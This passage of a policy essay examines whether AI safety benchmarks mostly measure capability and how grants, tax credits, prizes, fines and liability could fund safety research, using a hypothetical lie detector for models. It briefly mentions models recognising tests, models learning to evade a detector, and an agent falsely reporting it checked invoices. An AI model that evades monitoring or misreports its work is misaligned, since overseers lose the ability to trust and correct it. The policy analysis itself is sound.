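Later studies find a weaker connection between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment results across 21 models. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16. Among models from the same company, the correlation was positive for some companies and negative for others, with an average close to zero. Models of similar capability from different companies also differed in safety.

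*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what AI agents are inclined to do with dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between capability and safety. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had analysed the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a test of alignment.

These results partly agree with *Safetywashing*, which also found that tests of moral knowledge followed capability more closely than tests of behaviour did. The choice of models also matters, because Ren and colleagues included some very small ones, and size probably affects almost every score over such a wide range.

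A model's safety seems to depend heavily on which company trains it. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), Mistral Large scored 0.17 for safety and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 0.89. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored slightly below a similar model without reasoning training, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Outsiders can see large differences in how models behave, but it is harder to tell whether new research caused them or whether one company made more use of widely known methods.

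Several problems make even the better tests unreliable as a basis for payments or fines:

- Tests wear out. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request in one set of harmful requests, so the set could no longer show which of them was safest.
- One safety score may not predict another. Two of the agent tests in the same study added no significant information about how well models resisted jailbreaks.
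- Definitions change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that researchers have usually counted refusals, but that newer work also considers how helpful a safe answer is. A more capable model can probably write a more helpful refusal, which brings capability back into the score.
- Models can recognize tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not as reliably as people could.

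### When tax officials draw the line

Tax authorities have long had to decide what counts as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied what companies do when a large tax cut depends on that decision. Under China's InnoCom programme, a company that spent enough of its revenue on research could pay 15 percent tax on its profits instead of the standard 25 percent. From 2008, the threshold was 6 percent of sales for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones.

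Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million. If it reported another 5 million of research spending, bringing the total to 3 percent of sales, its tax bill would fall by 10 million. It could hire more scientists, or it could relabel 5 million of travel and office costs as research.

The researchers used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year and found that companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had a separate tax break, started clustering in the same way after the government abolished that break in 2008.

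Chinese accounting rules made it possible to look for relabelling. Companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, so relabelling other administrative costs as research lowers the other costs they report. Those other costs fell abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Some of these companies may instead have actually moved money into research, or counted research they had previously overlooked. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a model of how companies choose between real and relabelled research to estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled.

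British officials have struggled to draw the same line. HMRC, the UK tax authority, can examine only a limited number of claims for research tax relief in detail. When it began checking small and medium-sized companies at random, its estimate of error and fraud in 2020–21 rose from 3.6 to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that almost a third of the sampled claims involved no qualifying research at all. This is consistent with the evidence that British tax relief increased patenting, because a subsidy can pay for both real inventions and bad claims.

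More checking helped reduce error and fraud. HMRC doubled its staff working on these claims, and its estimate of the error and fraud rate for 2024–25 was 5.9 percent, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?* But strict checking can also block legitimate claims. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* notes that tribunals found HMRC had wrongly refused such claims in several recent cases.

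A tax credit for AI safety research would require a finer distinction. In China, companies moved money between research and office costs, which leave different receipts. An AI developer abusing the credit would relabel capability research as safety research, and the same engineers might do both on the same chips. Neither the Chinese nor the British percentage is a forecast for AI. HMRC's random checks left out large businesses, and a frontier developer might be more careful than a poorly advised small company.

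#### Arbel's reply

Arbel accepts that officials will find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. But he argues that companies have no good reason to divert a modest subsidy into capability research, and that getting caught would damage their reputation.

But a company doesn't have to divert anything, because it can claim the credit for capability research it was going to do anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $400 million on making its agents more reliable for customers. If it describes the project as robustness research, a 25 percent credit on all qualifying spending would be worth $100 million, and the research wouldn't change. The Chinese companies didn't need an elaborate scheme either. Embarrassment would deter a developer only if outsiders could show that its label was wrong, which they often couldn't.

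Rich AI companies care about research tax breaks. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion article, supports OpenAI's request to change which computing costs count towards the existing US research credit. The request is good evidence that a developer wouldn't ignore a tax credit for safety research.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose rules to limit abuse. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, writes in his review of an earlier draft that they would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as staff training, alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine those categories as the field matures. According to a summary on Arbel's website, companies would also have to file detailed safety documentation, and the Internal Revenue Service would draw on its experience with research credits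 and on new industry benchmarks.

Documentation would expose a company that never did the work, but not one that did capability research and called it safety research. The tax service has mostly had to distinguish research from other spending. Benchmarks could make the problem worse, because officials might choose ones on which scores rise with capability. The proposal to take back tax benefits after a serious safety failure is stronger because it doesn't depend on what a company called its research, but it does nothing until a failure comes to light.

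Chen, Liu and colleagues find that when companies can easily relabel other spending as research, a programme with a threshold may buy more real research for the money than an ordinary credit, because officials can concentrate their audits on fewer companies. An AI safety credit would have few large claimants anyway, so the government could pay independent machine-learning researchers to examine a random sample of each developer's projects and measure how the work changed the safety and capability of the same model. The auditors would have to choose the tests, because developers would pick the ones that made their work look best. Some projects would still be impossible to classify, but crude relabelling would become risky.

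### Five tools and one discovery

How much all this matters depends on the policy, because each tool requires someone to judge a different thing.

| Tool | What someone has to judge | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Whether a proposal is promising | Expert reviewers, before the research |
| Tax credit | Whether spending fits a definition | Tax officials, after the spending |
| Prize | Whether a result passes a test | The prize's judges, after the discovery |
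| Fine | Whether a company met a standard of conduct | A regulator, after an inspection |
| Liability | Whether a system caused harm | A court, after the harm |

Suppose a research team thinks it can detect when a model is being deceptive. The team records the model's internal activity while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then trains a small program to tell the two apart. If the detector works, a developer could use it to stop a model from lying about what it has done.

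A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. If a model learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it, its answer is honest but not truthful. A lie detector trained on wrong answers may therefore learn to find mistakes instead of lies. Researchers often use TruthfulQA in experiments on deception, although its scores mostly rise with a model's capability.

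#### Paying for the detector

Grants require less measurement than other subsidies or penalties do. Reviewers have to decide whether an idea is worth trying, and they can ask how the team will separate lies from mistakes. They may still fund the wrong project, because researchers have a reason to present ordinary work on accuracy as work on deception. Ren and colleagues list such grant applications among the causes of safetywashing. But if reviewers choose badly, they lose one grant, perhaps £450,000 at the Alignment Project's average, and can correct the mistake in the next round.

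With a tax credit, the more a company spends on product research misclassified as safety research, the more subsidy is wasted. Suppose a developer spends $4 million on the detector and $80 million on making its chatbot's answers more accurate, which customers already want. If it reports both as transparency research, a 25 percent credit pays $1 million for the detector and $20 million for the chatbot, so about 95 percent of the subsidy goes to ordinary product research.

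A prize avoids that problem because it pays only for a detector that works, but someone has to write the test. Suppose the judges collect 500 lies and 500 honest answers. The winning detector catches 450 of the lies and wrongly flags five honest answers, so 99 percent of its alarms are correct. In ordinary use, perhaps only one answer in 10,000 is a lie. In a million answers, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct, and users would probably start ignoring them.

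The judges also need answers that they know are lies. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie, but a detector that catches these lies may miss the ones a model tells without being told to. Careful judges would keep some kinds of deception secret until the final test, but the prize would still reward detecting lies that people know how to produce.

#### Punishing a developer without one

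A regulator could fine a developer whose model sets off an approved lie detector too often. The developer would then train the model until the detector stopped going off, and the model might become more honest or just learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The fine would also punish developers for using a more sensitive detector, because a more sensitive one would find more lies. It would be safer to fine developers for failing to run the detector or for hiding the results, which is a less ambitious standard but one an inspector can check.

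The regulator would also need to specify how broadly the developer must test. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, most models did slightly worse when the requests weren't in English, so a developer that tested only in English could meet a badly written standard and leave people who use other languages less protected.

Companies will try to influence which detector the regulator approves. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes how technologies that companies present as safety measures can also help them avoid existing rules or shape future ones. A developer that already owns a detector has a reason to recommend it as the legal standard, even if a rival's works better.

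Liability doesn't require anyone to define deception. If an AI agent tells a company that it has checked its invoices when it hasn't, and the company loses $2 million, a court can award the company that amount without deciding whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The developer then has a reason to prevent both. But the most successful lies don't lead to lawsuits, because nobody discovers them.

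Liability for negligence could even discourage safety research. If a developer runs a detector, a victim's lawyer could use the records of its alarms to argue that the developer knew about the problem. A developer that never looked would have no such records. Strict liability mostly removes this disadvantage, because the developer pays whether or not it knew.

A grant is therefore the best choice for a detector at this stage, because reviewers can judge the idea before anyone knows how to measure success. A prize would make more sense once researchers have built a test with realistic numbers of lies, and a fine would make more sense once independent teams have confirmed that the detector works on several companies' models.

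### Safety research that speeds up capability

Even honest safety research can make AI more capable. The team's detector might help a developer train a chatbot that invents fewer facts, and the developer could use the extra revenue to train a larger model.

Safety research that also raises capability can still lower total risk. Suppose again that total risk equals capability multiplied by the risk per unit of capability. A technique that cuts the risk per unit by 30 percent and raises capability by 20 percent lowers total risk by 16 percent, because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. If it raised capability by 50 percent, total risk would rise by 5 percent. Safety tests alone couldn't distinguish these cases. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable model may be more truthful and also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

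The usual reply is that companies would have developed any technique that makes products more useful, even without a grant. This is often plausible, as with training on human ratings. But if the grant didn't make the technique arrive any sooner, it produced no extra safety either, so a funder who makes this argument can't also take credit for the technique's safety benefit.

More often, a grant probably makes a technique available sooner. If the technique arrives a year early, people get both its safety benefit and its added capability a year early, so the calculation above still applies. The reply is stronger when companies would have gained the same capability by another route that did nothing for safety, because the grant then improves safety without making AI much more capable than it would have been.

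A funder should therefore ask who else would pay for a project. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve, because the others may go away as models get larger. By that standard, making chatbots answer science questions more accurately is a poor use of safety money, and making them less sycophantic or more resistant to jailbreaks is a better one.

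That rule has exceptions. A problem that larger models will eventually solve could still do serious harm before then. People will also need some way to supervise systems that know more than they do, even though the oversight tests in *Safetywashing* mostly measured capability. In these cases, a funder could pay for the work that companies are least likely to do themselves, such as having an independent team try to make a new oversight method fail.
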